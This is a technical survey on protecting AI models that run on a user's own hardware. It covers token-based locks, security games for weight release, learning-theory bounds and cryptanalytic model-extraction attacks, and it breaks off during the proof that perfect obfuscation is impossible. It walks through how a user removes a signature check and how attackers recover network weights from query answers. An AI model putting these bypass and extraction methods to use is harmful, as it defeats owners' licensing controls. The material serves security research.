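# Protecting an AI model that runs on the user's own hardware: what obfuscation, cryptography and trusted hardware can and cannot guarantee

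## Running an owner's model on a machine the user controls

Protecting a locally run AI model means letting someone use it on their own computer without giving them full control of the model. The owner trained the model and wants to keep some control of it, whether to charge for its use, restrict what people do with it, or stop it from spreading. The user runs the model on a machine they control. Most users may be honest, but the owner cannot tell in advance which ones are, so research on the subject treats every user as a possible attacker.

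Owners can choose among several kinds of protection. Software obfuscation rewrites a program to make it hard to understand or change. Cryptographic methods compute on encrypted weights, so the machine never holds readable ones. Trusted hardware runs the model in a region of the processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read. In tracing, the owner hides marks in the model to recognise a copy later, although this does not by itself prevent any attack.

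### What the owner hands over

A neural network consists of an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture sets how many layers the calculation has, what arithmetic each performs, and how results flow from one to the next. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the calculation gives good answers. Inference means running the calculation on a new input. Architectures are often public, and most of a model's value is in its weights. Training them often costs millions of dollars, as Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*.

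*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, describes how a model is stored and run on the device. The model file holds the network's structure, its weights, the expected form of inputs and outputs, and aids such as the vocabulary that turns text into numbers. A runtime library loads this file, sets aside memory for intermediate results and sends each operation to the main processor, the graphics chip or a dedicated AI accelerator. The file usually follows a standard format that an attacker can recognise immediately, such as Google's LiteRT or Apple's Core ML.

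Many owners avoid all this by keeping the model on a server and selling answers over the internet. But some customers insist on running the model locally, because private data stays on the device, answers come without a network delay, and the model works offline. A hospital, for example, may be unable to send patient records to an outside company. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, add that a server's customers cannot check which model is answering, since the provider can change it without telling them. The usual alternative is to publish the weights, but then the owner cannot charge for use or enforce any rules about it. Cheng and colleagues want a model that people can run locally but that is useful only with the owner's authorisation. They call this OML, for "Open-access, Monetizable, Loyal".

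### What control of the machine gives the user

Software-protection researchers call this opponent the man at the end, to distinguish him from the eavesdropper in the middle of a connection. The protected program has to run on a computer he owns. His powers include the following.

- He can read memory. Whatever numbers the processor calculates with sit somewhere in the machine at that moment, and a debugger can dump them to a file.
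- He can copy. A duplicate of the program works as well as the original, and *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) names the running of several copies in parallel among the standard ways of using software without permission.
- He can pause the program between any two instructions, for instance just after it has decrypted its weights.
- He can restore an earlier state. Suppose a trial version counts its uses on the local disk and stops at 100. The user saves an image of the whole machine before the first use, reloads the image after the hundredth, and the count starts again from zero.
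- He can alter the code, and the weights as well. He can also cut out a fragment and run it elsewhere, a trick that *Resilient Self-Debugging Software Protection* (2020) mentions as a way around copy protection.
- He can try any input, as often as he likes. A company that sells answers from a server can log suspicious questions, slow them down or close the account. Nobody watches a local copy.

The program also cannot rely on the operating system for help, because the user may have replaced it or may be running everything inside an emulator, a program that imitates a whole computer. The defender can therefore rely only on what is inside the protected program and on remote servers.

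Ordinary encryption does little to protect a model running on the user's machine. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. An owner can use this to protect a model file on its way to the customer. To run the model, however, a conventional processor needs the weights in readable form, so either the decryption key or the decrypted weights end up in memory that the user can read.

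De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, says that current practical techniques cannot prevent attacks completely, and that attackers with enough time and resources always succeed. De Sutter, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research*, a survey of 571 papers, start from the same premise and say defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than it brings in. Both works leave out cryptographic obfuscation, which they consider unready for general use, so their conclusions apply to the tools on sale today, not to what is possible in principle. The economic aim is harder to meet than it sounds because, as De Sutter points out, anyone can reuse an attack tool once it is published. With a model, an attacker may publish the unlocked weights themselves, and then nobody else needs to repeat the attack.

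Researchers classify attackers by how much they can see. A black-box attacker, such as the customer of a remote server, can only submit inputs and receive outputs. A grey-box attacker also gets some leakage from the machine, such as how long a step takes or how much power the chip draws. A white-box attacker can see and change all of the code, the stored values and the running state. Huang and colleagues make similar distinctions for phones, between attackers who control only the inputs, those who obtain the model file, and those who observe or disturb the process while it runs. A user who controls the machine, known as the "man at the end", has white-box access unless special hardware removes some of it. This user can also do everything a black-box attacker can, and so could still learn from the program's outputs even if its internals were perfectly hidden.

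### A lock that the user can delete

The most obvious way to charge for each use relies on a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The program contains the model M and the owner's public key, and each use takes four steps.

1. The user has an input x and computes h(x), a short digest that is tied to x. The input itself never leaves the machine.
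2. The user sends h(x) to the owner, perhaps with a payment.
3. The owner signs h(x) and sends back the signature p. This is the token: it authorises the model to answer this one input.
4. The program checks p against h(x) and, if the check succeeds, runs the model.

In outline the program looks like this:

```
answer(x, p):
    if Verify(owner_key, h(x), p) is false:
        return nothing
    return M(x)
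```

Breaking the signature is hopeless for any attacker anyone knows of. The user has no need to try. He finds the test and deletes it:

```
answer(x, p):
    return M(x)
```

The model now answers every query, with or without a token. The user could also leave the test in place and either replace the owner's public key with his own, so that he can sign his own tokens, or make Verify always report success. If the weights are in a standard file, the easiest method is to load them into an ordinary inference library, which doesn't check for tokens.

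The signature scheme guarantees that only the owner can make a valid token, and nobody else made one. The protection failed because M(x) does not depend on the token. The token check and the model are separate pieces of code in the same program. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the check must be built so deeply into the model's calculation that removing it would destroy what the model has learned. They call this verifier entanglement.

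They also use three numbers to define how an authorised model should behave in ordinary use. With a valid token, its output should be within a small distance ε_utility of the original model's output. With an invalid token, its output should differ from the original's by more than a larger distance ε_robust. The running time should grow by at most a fraction ε_overhead. The signature lock does extremely well on these criteria because it gives either the exact answer or none, and adds only one signature check. But the criteria apply only to the program as the owner shipped it, and don't cover a user who edits it.

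### Five different goals

"Protecting the model" can mean at least five things, and a method that achieves one of them may do nothing for the next.

1. Secrecy of the weights: the user cannot learn the numbers that training produced.
2. Resistance to extraction: the user cannot produce a stand-alone model that does about as well as the protected one, whatever its weights. Such a model goes by the name of surrogate.
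3. Authorisation of each use: the program gives good answers only on inputs for which the owner has issued a token.
4. Limits on copying and use: the user cannot run more copies, or run them more often, than the licence allows.
5. Tracing of copies: the owner can recognise the model when it turns up somewhere else, and perhaps tell which customer leaked it.

Keeping the weights secret does not prevent extraction, because a user can train a surrogate on the protected model's answers without seeing the weights. Authorisation does not limit repeated use. In the scheme above, the token for a given input never expires and works on every copy of the program, so a user who has paid for an answer once can obtain it again any number of times, on any copy. This hardly matters for a medical scan, since nobody needs the same scan diagnosed twice, but it matters a good deal if customers tend to ask the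 same questions and can share their tokens.

What an owner needs depends on why they want control, and Cheng and colleagues distinguish between collecting payment and enforcing a policy. An owner who mainly wants to be paid can act after the fact. Customers deposit collateral, the owner looks for unlicensed use, and offenders lose their deposit. If the purpose is to stop the model from giving dangerous answers, the refusal has to happen before the computation, because a fine afterward comes too late.

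### Extraction and forgery as games

Cryptographers state such goals precisely as games. A game is an experiment between a challenger, who follows fixed rules, and an adversary, who may use any strategy within given resource limits. The scheme is secure if no adversary within those limits wins with more than a stated probability. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in the security parameter, a number such as the key length that the designer can increase for more security. A probability is negligible if, as that parameter grows, it eventually falls below one divided by any polynomial. A hardness assumption is an unproven but well-tested belief that no efficient algorithm solves some problem, such as factoring the product of two large primes. Nearly every security proof shows that if a hardness assumption holds, no efficient adversary can win with more than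 negligible probability.

Cheng and colleagues define two games for an authorised model. In both, the adversary has white-box access to the released program, running time t, and N tokens from the owner for inputs of his choice. The extraction game goes like this:

1. The adversary studies the program and uses his N tokens, which gives him N inputs with their tokens and correct answers.
2. He hands over a stand-alone model M′.
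3. The challenger draws a fresh input x* from the distribution of ordinary inputs, excluding the N that the adversary has already used.
4. The adversary wins if M′(x*) lies within ε_utility of M(x*).

A scheme is (t, N, ε_ME)-extraction-resistant if every efficient adversary with running time t wins with probability at most ε_ME, which depends on t and N. The forgery game starts the same way. The challenger then reveals the fresh input x*, and the adversary produces a token p* for it. The adversary wins if the released program, given x* and p*, answers within ε_utility of M(x*), even if p* is not a valid token.

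The signature lock resists forgery as well as the signature scheme does, because the forgery game runs the adversary's token through the program as the owner released it, with the test still there. In the extraction game, the adversary deletes the test, submits M and wins every time, with N = 0 and t a few minutes. A scheme can therefore resist forgery without resisting extraction. However, a scheme that resists extraction also resists forgery, or nearly so, because an adversary who can forge tokens for fresh inputs can combine the released program and his forging routine into a stand-alone model that needs no owner. The extraction game allows this because it doesn't limit the size or form of M′. Extraction resistance is therefore the most important requirement, and unforgeable tokens alone guarantee little.

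The budgets t and N also need care. A user with enough money can ignore the released program and train a comparable model from scratch, so no scheme can guarantee anything once t is large enough to allow that. The owner partly controls N by deciding how many tokens to issue, but each token a customer pays for also provides a worked example for training a surrogate.

The winning probability can also mislead. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" agrees with a good model for detecting it on about 99 fresh scans out of 100. The program therefore wins the extraction game about 99% of the time without any access to the model. For that model and that distribution of inputs, ε_ME cannot be much below 0.99, however good the protection is. The bound is informative only when compared with the winning probability of an adversary who never saw the protected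 program.

Cheng and colleagues also prove three theorems. The first is that no scheme is secure against an adversary with unlimited time and tokens. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation (a form of program scrambling with a mathematical guarantee) would be enough to build a scheme. The third is that N must stay below a limit that depends on the model's complexity.

### Three games for released weights

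Yang and colleagues consider a different kind of product, in which the owner transforms the original weights W into a released version W′ that anyone may run without asking for tokens. The owner hopes that W′ is worth less to a thief than W. They describe such a weight release scheme by five procedures: Train produces W from data, Run does inference with W, KGen makes a private and a public key where the scheme needs them, Release turns W into W′, and Run′ does inference with W′. A scheme is correct if the output of Run′ on W′ is always within a small threshold of distance from the output of Run on W. The definition allows this difference because neural networks rarely reproduce a result exactly.

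In the weight-recovery game, the adversary receives W′ and the public key and must produce weights that match W to within the threshold. The scheme is secure if every efficient adversary succeeds with negligible probability. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's size often fixes the security parameter of a real scheme, so the parameter may not be adjustable and "negligible" loses some of its precision.

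They call this goal too weak to describe real-world security, and a network with two hidden units shows why. The network takes one number x. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what remains by an outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the two results. Suppose one unit has weights 2 and 3, and the other has weights 5 and 1. For x = 4, the output is 8 × 3 + 20 × 1 = 44. Swapping the units changes the list of weights from (2, 3, 5, 1) to (5, 1, 2, 3). Every entry changes, and the Euclidean distance between the two lists is about 5.1, thousands of times the threshold of 0.001 that Yang and colleagues give as an example. Yet the output stays the same for every x, because the order of a sum makes no difference. Rescaling a unit's weights can also leave the output unchanged. For example, a unit with weights 4 and 1.5 does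 exactly what the unit with weights 2 and 3 did.

A scheme can pass the weight-recovery game and still be worthless to the owner. For example, Release could simply shuffle the hidden units of a large network at random. Training normally begins from random values that favour no position, so the shuffled file doesn't reveal the original order. The adversary's chance of guessing the order of n units is one in n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is practically zero for a layer of a thousand units. But the user still gets a model exactly as good as the owner's. Such reorderings may have other uses. Choi, in *Secret Coordinates*, investigates whether applying them under a secret key can make unauthorised editing of a released model harder, and states that keeping the model's function confidential is not the objective.

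The weight-recovery game does help show when a scheme has failed. If an attack recovers the weights, the scheme doesn't meet even the most lenient standard. Yang and colleagues use the game this way against TaylorMLP, which publishes a rewritten and deliberately slow version of the weights.

Their efficient-inference game covers schemes that protect a model by slowing it down. Some owners want to give away a slow version and sell the fast one, and TaylorMLP aims for a slowdown of up to eight times. In the game, the adversary receives W′ and an input x, and must produce the same answer as Run′ with less computation. Without this limit on computation, an efficient adversary could beat every scheme by training a small, fast surrogate on the slow model's outputs. Within the limit, the adversary may use any shortcut that works, including quantisation, which reduces computation by storing the weights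 with fewer digits.

Security in this game implies security against weight recovery if Run′ takes much more computation than recovering the weights and running Run together. The proof is by contrapositive. Suppose adversary A can recover the weights W. Adversary B can then call A to obtain W, run the fast original on x and return the answer, which wins the game under this condition. The condition is demanding because the game counts the whole attack against a single input. If Run′ takes ten seconds per answer and recovering the weights takes ten minutes, B's first answer takes far longer than running Run′, so the proof does not apply, even though B can answer every later question at full speed. A version of the game that spread the attack's computation over many inputs would capture the loss the owner fears.

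*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* models its indistinguishability game on the standard definition of secure encryption, under which an attacker who knows two messages cannot tell which one a ciphertext contains. The challenger trains twice on the same data to get two different sets of weights, W₀ and W₁, then secretly picks one by coin toss and releases it as W′. The adversary sees W₀, W₁, W′ and the public key, and must say which set the challenger released. A blind guess is right half the time, so the adversary's advantage is defined as twice the distance between its success rate and one half.

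This property also implies security against weight recovery. If A can recover the original weights from W′, B can compare the result with W₀ and output "0" if they match and "1" if they do not. When A succeeds with probability a, B is right with probability about (1 + a)/2, an advantage of about a. The argument requires W₀ and W₁ to differ enough that no recovered weights could match both, which is normally true of two separate training runs of a large network. Yang and colleagues do not prove that efficient inference implies indistinguishability, or the reverse.

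However, hardly any useful scheme can pass the indistinguishability game as it stands, because the released model has to give correct answers. Two training runs seldom produce models that agree on every input. The adversary can look for an input on which W₀ and W₁ give clearly different answers, run W′ on it, and see which of the two it matches. W′ has to match one of them to be a faithful release. Only a limit on computation too tight for a handful of ordinary runs would prevent this attack. Encryption avoids the problem because a ciphertext doesn't have to work as a program. A scheme might pass a version of the game restricted to pairs of weights that compute the same function, like the two orderings of the small network above. Indistinguishability obfuscation relies on the same restriction.

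## What the user can learn from the model's answers alone

Even if an owner could hide a model's weights perfectly, the user would still receive the answers they pay for and could train a copy on them. The number of answers needed, and the work of turning them into a copy, vary from model to model.

### Unlimited answers defeat every scheme

The first theorem of Cheng and colleagues, that no scheme withstands an adversary with unlimited time and tokens, has a proof in two cases.

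If the model accepts only finitely many inputs, the adversary can obtain a token for each one, run the released program on it and record the answer in a table. After that, he can look up any answer without a token. Every model on a digital computer has finitely many inputs, but the table quickly becomes too large to build as the inputs get larger. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, it would have 256^784 rows, a number with 1,889 digits.

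If the inputs vary continuously, no table can hold them all, so the adversary fits a function instead. He draws random inputs from the distribution of ordinary inputs and collects the authorised answers. He then takes a family H of functions that contains the model M, such as all networks with M's architecture, and picks the member with the smallest average error on those answers. This is called empirical risk minimisation. If H is not too flexible, then as the answers accumulate, the average error on the sample approaches the average error over all ordinary inputs for every member of H at once. M has no error on the sample, so the function he picks has none either, and its average error on new ordinary inputs shrinks toward zero.

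This argument applies equally to obfuscation, encryption and enclaves because it doesn't depend on how the owner protects the program. However, it is a weak guide to what users can do in practice, because nobody has unlimited tokens.

### How many answers are enough

Theorem 3 of Cheng and colleagues, the one that limits the number of tokens, gives a finite number of answers that is enough for a copy. They assume that M's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and that the adversary's inputs are independent random draws from the ordinary distribution. The result uses these quantities:

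- N is the number of authorised answers the adversary collects.
- ε is the mean squared error that he will tolerate in his copy, averaged over fresh inputs.
- δ is the probability of failure that he will tolerate.
- d is the pseudo-dimension of the family H, a measure of its flexibility.
- C is a fixed constant that does not depend on the other quantities.

If N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ the copy has a mean squared error of at most ε.

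If each of m inputs has a threshold, a function's value at each input is either above the threshold or not, which gives 2^m possible patterns. The pseudo-dimension of a family of functions is the largest m for which some choice of inputs and thresholds lets the family produce every pattern. Straight lines f(x) = ax + b have pseudo-dimension 2. They can produce all four patterns for any two different inputs, whatever the thresholds, but for any three inputs and thresholds, no straight line can produce at least one of the patterns.

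The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H has a gap of at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/N) between its error on the sample and its error on fresh inputs. The copy's error on the sample is zero, so its error on fresh inputs is at most this bound. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for N gives the formula.

An adversary whose copy has a small mean squared error ε is also likely to win the extraction game, in which the copy has to come within ε_utility of M on a fresh input. If ε_utility is also a squared error, the copy's error can exceed it on at most a fraction ε/ε_utility of inputs, because otherwise those errors alone would push the mean above ε. With ε = 0.001 and ε_utility = 0.01, the adversary wins at least 90% of the time.

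*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows how d depends on a neural network's size. It covers networks with one output whose units respond in straight-line pieces, such as the units in the earlier two-unit example, which replace a negative sum with zero and are called ReLUs. For W weights and L layers, the largest possible pseudo-dimension lies between a constant times W × L × log(W/L) and another constant times W × L × log W.

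A modest language model might have W = 7 billion and L = 32. The upper expression is then 224 billion times about 33, the base-2 logarithm of W, or about 7 trillion before its constant. Bartlett and colleagues also give an upper bound with all the constants filled in. For a fully connected network of 32 layers with about 14,800 units each, that bound is about 3.6 trillion, or some 500 for every weight. If the adversary accepts ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) is less than 5, which is negligible. With C = 1, the formula gives 3.6 trillion divided by 0.0001, or 36 quadrillion answers. Collecting them at a thousand a second would take over a million years. The bound does not strictly apply to a real language model, which also multiplies its intermediate results with one another and has many outputs, so the figure only indicates an order of magnitude.

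### Why staying under the cap does not make a model safe

Cheng and colleagues read the formula as a cap on the number of tokens an owner can issue while still preventing copies of a given accuracy. An adversary able to carry out the fit would succeed with more tokens than the cap, so staying below it is necessary to stop them. But staying below it is not sufficient, and it would be a serious mistake to conclude that a 7-billion-parameter model is safe until someone has bought 36 quadrillion answers.

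The formula gives a number of answers that is enough for any function in the family, including the most intricate one that 7 billion weights can express, but M may be far simpler. The 1/ε² dependence also overstates the number needed when the family contains M exactly, which learning theorists call the realisable case. Cheng and colleagues note that for yes-or-no answers in this case, the number grows roughly with 1/ε, which cuts the count by a factor of up to a hundred at ε = 0.01. The theorem also assumes that the adversary draws inputs at random, although a user with his own copy of the program can choose them.

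The paper proposes withholding some layers from the user, by encryption or in an enclave, and pricing tokens so that relearning those layers has a known cost, equal to the price per answer times the number of answers needed, plus the cost of training. It describes this as a provable lower bound on the cost of theft, but Theorem 3 only shows how many answers suffice, and a thief might need fewer. Learning theory does have lower bounds, but they apply to the hardest functions in a family, and an owner has no proof that his model is one of them.

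The formula may also make theft look easier than it is, because it counts the answers needed but leaves out the computation. Empirical risk minimisation means finding the best-fitting member of H, and nobody knows an efficient way to guarantee that for neural networks. Blum and Rivest proved that even deciding whether a three-unit network can fit a given list of inputs and answers is NP-complete, so most computer scientists expect no efficient general method. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) cites this result but adds that it is unlikely to stop an attacker who chooses the inputs, and the paper's own attack is an example.

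### Exact copies of small networks

A network of ReLU units is a function made of flat pieces. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output changes at a constant rate, and when a unit switches, the rate jumps. These jumps reveal the weights. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × max(0, 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6) + max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 5)

The adversary does not know this formula and can only ask for values of f. He fixes x₂ = 1 and increases x₁ from zero. The output has slope 1 until x₁ = 1 and slope 7 after that, so a unit switches at (1, 1). Cryptanalysts call this a critical point of the unit. The slope jumps by 6 in the direction of x₁. He repeats the measurement in the direction of x₂, where the slope goes from −1 to 11, a jump of 12. The unit's incoming weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2. If he takes them to be 1 and 2, the constant term must be −3, because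 the unit's sum is zero at the critical point. The true values are twice as large, at 2, 4 and −6, but he can compensate by doubling the outgoing weight.

The sign is harder to recover. A unit that computes max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) and one that computes max(0, −x₁ − 2x₂ + 3) bend the output along the same line and by the same amount. But they are active on opposite sides of that line, and no rescaling turns one into the other.

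Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, built an attack on deep networks from this idea:

1. Search along lines through the input space for points where the slope jumps.
2. At each critical point, measure the jump in many directions to get the unit's weights up to a common factor. Cryptanalysts call this list of ratios the unit's signature.
3. Find the sign for each unit.
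4. Compute what the layer passes on, treat the rest as a network with one layer fewer, and start again.

The attack extracted a digit-recognition network with 100,480 parameters in under an hour, using 2^21.5 (about 3 million) queries, or roughly 30 per parameter. The copy's output never differed from the original's by more than 2^−25, about 3 × 10^−8. With C = 1, Theorem 3 would require more than 10^36 random answers for a copy that accurate, so an owner should take little comfort from the cap.

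Carlini and colleagues assume conditions that favour the attacker, who knows the architecture, can submit any input, and sees the raw numerical output, computed with 64-bit precision. But they don't assume that the attacker can see the program, and they say explicitly that the setting covers obfuscated models that an owner has made public.

The method worked only on small networks because, beyond the first layers, it had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 units has 2^256 of them. Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a test they call the neuron wiggle. At a critical point of the chosen unit, the attacker nudges the input in a direction that changes this unit's sum a lot and the other units' sums only a little, then nudges it the opposite way. The output usually moves more on the side where the unit is on, because the unit blocks the change when it is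 off. Other units can mask this effect at any one point, so the attacker takes a vote over 200 critical points. At three queries per point, a layer of 256 units needs 153,600 queries, plus those used to find the points.

They tried this on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million parameters, and put the time to recover all the signs at about 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The experiment started from correct signatures and recovered only the signs. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues point out in *Navigating the Deep* (2025) that the known method for finding signatures failed in practice beyond the third layer, so nobody could have carried out the whole attack on that classifier.

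Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. The equations for a deep unit's signature often lacked enough independent measurements to determine it, and the attack wrongly attributed bends from deeper layers to the layer being recovered. After fixing both problems, they ran the first complete attack whose running time grows only polynomially with network size. On a digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers of eight units, the attack took about 300 million queries and under two hours on a desktop processor. That network has only about 6,700 weights, so depth raised the number of queries per parameter from 30 to tens of thousands.

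The copy was also incomplete. Liu and colleagues recovered 99.7% of the weights that could affect the output, but most of the weights in this network design are in the first layer, where they are easy to recover. Their better measure is coverage, the share of the input space on which no missing weight affects the output, and it was 75%. If a unit is never near its switching point while some unit in the layer before it is active, the attack cannot recover the weight between them with any number of queries, even if that weight affects the output for other inputs. On a network with layers of 16 units instead of eight, the attack failed in the seventh layer because rounding errors had built up.

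An attacker can still extract a model when the program returns only a label, such as "cat", and so gives no slope to measure. The boundary between two labels bends wherever a unit switches, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) uses these bends to recover the parameters. *Normal Alignment* (2026) gave a faster way to find the signs from labels, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reported complete attacks on trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 units. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of random test inputs, but gathering the necessary boundary points still took a great many queries.

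Researchers are relaxing the other conditions too. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address attackers who do not know the architecture, which would be the case if the owner had hidden it along with the weights. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) studies the 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that is common in practice. A network with ten outputs gives ten measurements of the same signature per query, and combining them makes the estimate more accurate without extra queries, particularly at 32 bits. Some of the paper's other refinements make the results worse at lower precision, so low-precision arithmetic is still an obstacle. Other work defends a network by reshaping its weights during training. One such defence, TraintoDefend,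 changes how similar the units' weights are, which is meant to make it harder for the attacker to sort the signatures. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack on it.

All of these targets are tiny compared with a language model. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 70,000 times the size of the network that Carlini and colleagues copied in 2020. Most current language models also use smooth activation functions, which lack the critical points the method relies on, but their answers may still reveal the weights. Fefferman proved in 1994 that the outputs of a network with one common smooth function, the sigmoid, determine its architecture and weights, up to changes such as reordering the units. His proof assumes perfect knowledge of the outputs and does not give a practical attack.

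### One layer of a commercial language model

An attacker can recover one part of a large language model exactly from its outputs. At each step the model computes a list of internal numbers, and its last layer multiplies them by a matrix to get a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. If there are 1,024 internal numbers and 50,000 scores, every list of scores is a combination of the same 1,024 columns of the matrix. An attacker who collects a few thousand lists finds that only 1,024 of them are independent and that the rest are sums of multiples of those. This count is the model's width, and the lists give the attacker the matrix up to a change of coordinates.

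Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the whole last matrix of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found their widths to be 1,024 and 2,048. They also determined the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) describes how to narrow down the unknown change of coordinates, using the fact that the model rescales its internal numbers to lie on a sphere, and looks for traces of the layer below. The last matrix is still far from the whole model and can't be used to answer questions by itself, but the attack matters because it worked on a commercial system through its ordinary interface.

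### Copies that are merely good enough

A thief who wants a useful product can settle for a surrogate trained on the protected model's answers, a method called distillation. Tramèr and colleagues attacked commercial prediction services with simple query methods in 2016. According to Liu and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues later argued that a surrogate trained this way will not match the original on every input. This mismatch gives the owner little protection, because such a surrogate can still win the extraction game.

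Distillation is the more serious threat to a large model because it does not depend on the activation function, the precision of the arithmetic or knowledge of the architecture. Theorem 3 counts an answer as a single number, but a 500-word reply from a language model gives the surrogate hundreds of training examples, one for each choice of the next word. Neither theorem predicts how many replies it would take to distill a particular model. The owner can estimate this by training surrogates on larger and larger sets of the model's answers and noting when they become good enough to compete, though a thief with a better training method may need fewer.

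There is also a general reason to expect that an adversary can learn a useful model from its answers. The owner's model came from training on examples, so a feasible computation once found it or something equally good. An adversary may lack the owner's data and hardware, but he can use the model to label any input he likes. Unless the owner has added something to the model that ordinary training would not produce, whether an adversary can copy it this way depends mainly on how much he can spend.

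### Networks that nobody can learn from their answers

If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can learn every ReLU network above a certain fixed depth from its answers, even if the algorithm can choose the inputs freely and only has to reach a small constant squared error. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* for networks whose size grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The proof assumes that at least one of two well-studied problems is hard. One of them, Learning with Errors, amounts to solving linear equations that contain small random errors.

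The construction begins with a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key. Someone without the key and with limited computing power can't distinguish the function's answers from coin tosses, even on inputs they choose. Past coin tosses don't help predict the next one, so an algorithm that learned to predict the function's answers to new inputs could distinguish them from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition.

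Pseudorandom functions take strings of bits, whereas a neural network takes real numbers, and an attacker could probe the values in between for the kind of bends that exact extraction uses. Chen and colleagues close this gap by extending a technique of Daniely and Vardi. Their network rounds each input to a bit with a steep ramp and computes the pseudorandom function f on the result. It then subtracts a penalty that is large whenever an input falls on the slope of the ramp, and replaces negative results with zero. For a list of real inputs z, the output is therefore

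max(0, f(bits of z) − penalty(z))

Anyone can compute the penalty, so anyone who can query f on bits can work out the network's answer for every real z. Querying the network between bit values therefore reveals nothing more about f. The network's many bends come from the rounding and the penalty, both of which are public.

Such a network has pseudo-dimension at most polynomial in its size, so by Theorem 3 a polynomial number of random answers is enough to determine the network to good accuracy. But the learner has no efficient way to fit a network to those answers, so the owner could safely exceed the cap against efficient adversaries.

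A learner who can choose the inputs can efficiently learn a network with one hidden layer. For two hidden layers, Chen and colleagues prove that learning from random examples is hard, but their proof does not cover examples the learner chooses. Nobody knows the exact depth at which choosing the inputs stops helping. The theorem does not contradict the polynomial-time attacks on trained networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that their attack is a heuristic and can fail on some networks, and a network deliberately built around a secret key is close to the worst case for it.

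Commercial models do not necessarily share this protection. A pseudorandom function is hard to learn because no one without the key could find a pattern in its answers, whereas customers pay for a model that has learned the patterns in speech, images or text. A product could still include a hard-to-learn function, for instance if the owner added a component that depends on a secret key.

Hiding a program therefore protects a secret only if the function it computes is hard to learn from its answers. If users can collect enough answers to learn the function, even perfect hiding only makes them collect those answers and train on them instead of copying a file. The owner can make this harder by limiting the number of answers, but hiding the program will not stop a user who has enough of them. When anyone can reconstruct a function exactly from its answers, the reconstructed program meets the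 strictest definition of obfuscation, virtual black-box obfuscation, without any scrambling, because it reveals nothing that the answers had not already revealed.

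## Why no method can hide every program perfectly

If a model is hard to learn from its answers, its owner would want an obfuscator that works on any program. Such an obfuscator would turn a program into code that still runs, but from which an attacker could learn no more than from the program's answers. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator exists in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012, first version published in 2001).

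### What perfect hiding would mean

Virtual black-box obfuscation, or VBB for short, is the formal version of this wish. An obfuscator O has to meet three conditions for every program P:

1. The obfuscated program O(P) computes the same function as P.
2. O(P) is at most polynomially larger and slower than P.
3. For every efficient attacker A who reads O(P) and outputs a single bit, there is an efficient simulator S that has only black-box access to P and outputs 1 with almost the same probability.

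In symbols, the third condition is

|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1]| ≤ negl(size of P)

where S^P means that S can query P but cannot see its code, and negl is a negligible function. The simulator represents what anyone could have worked out from the program's answers. If some simulator can match A, then A gained nothing by reading the code.

The definition limits the attacker's output to a single bit because an attacker who may output anything can output O(P) itself, which is a working copy of P. Nobody can produce a working copy of a hard-to-learn function from black-box access alone, so no obfuscator could meet a definition that covered every possible output. The single bit can encode the answer to any yes-or-no question about the program, such as whether a certain weight is positive or whether a hidden key starts with a 1. Barak and colleagues chose this weak requirement because ruling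 it out also rules out every stronger one. They consider it already too weak for most of the uses people had in mind.

A user can defeat the signature lock by deleting one test. An obfuscator that limited the user to black-box access would fix this weakness, because the user could submit inputs and tokens and see the outputs but could not find the test or reach the model behind it.

### Two programs that nobody can hide together

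The proof starts with two secret strings, α and β, which the owner draws at random. Let each be 128 bits long. Program C returns β on the input α, and zeros on every other input. Program D takes another program as its input and checks whether that program turns α into β:

```
C(x):
    if x = α: return β
    return 000...0

D(P):
    if P(α) = β: return 1
    return 0
```

A third program, Z, returns zeros on every input.

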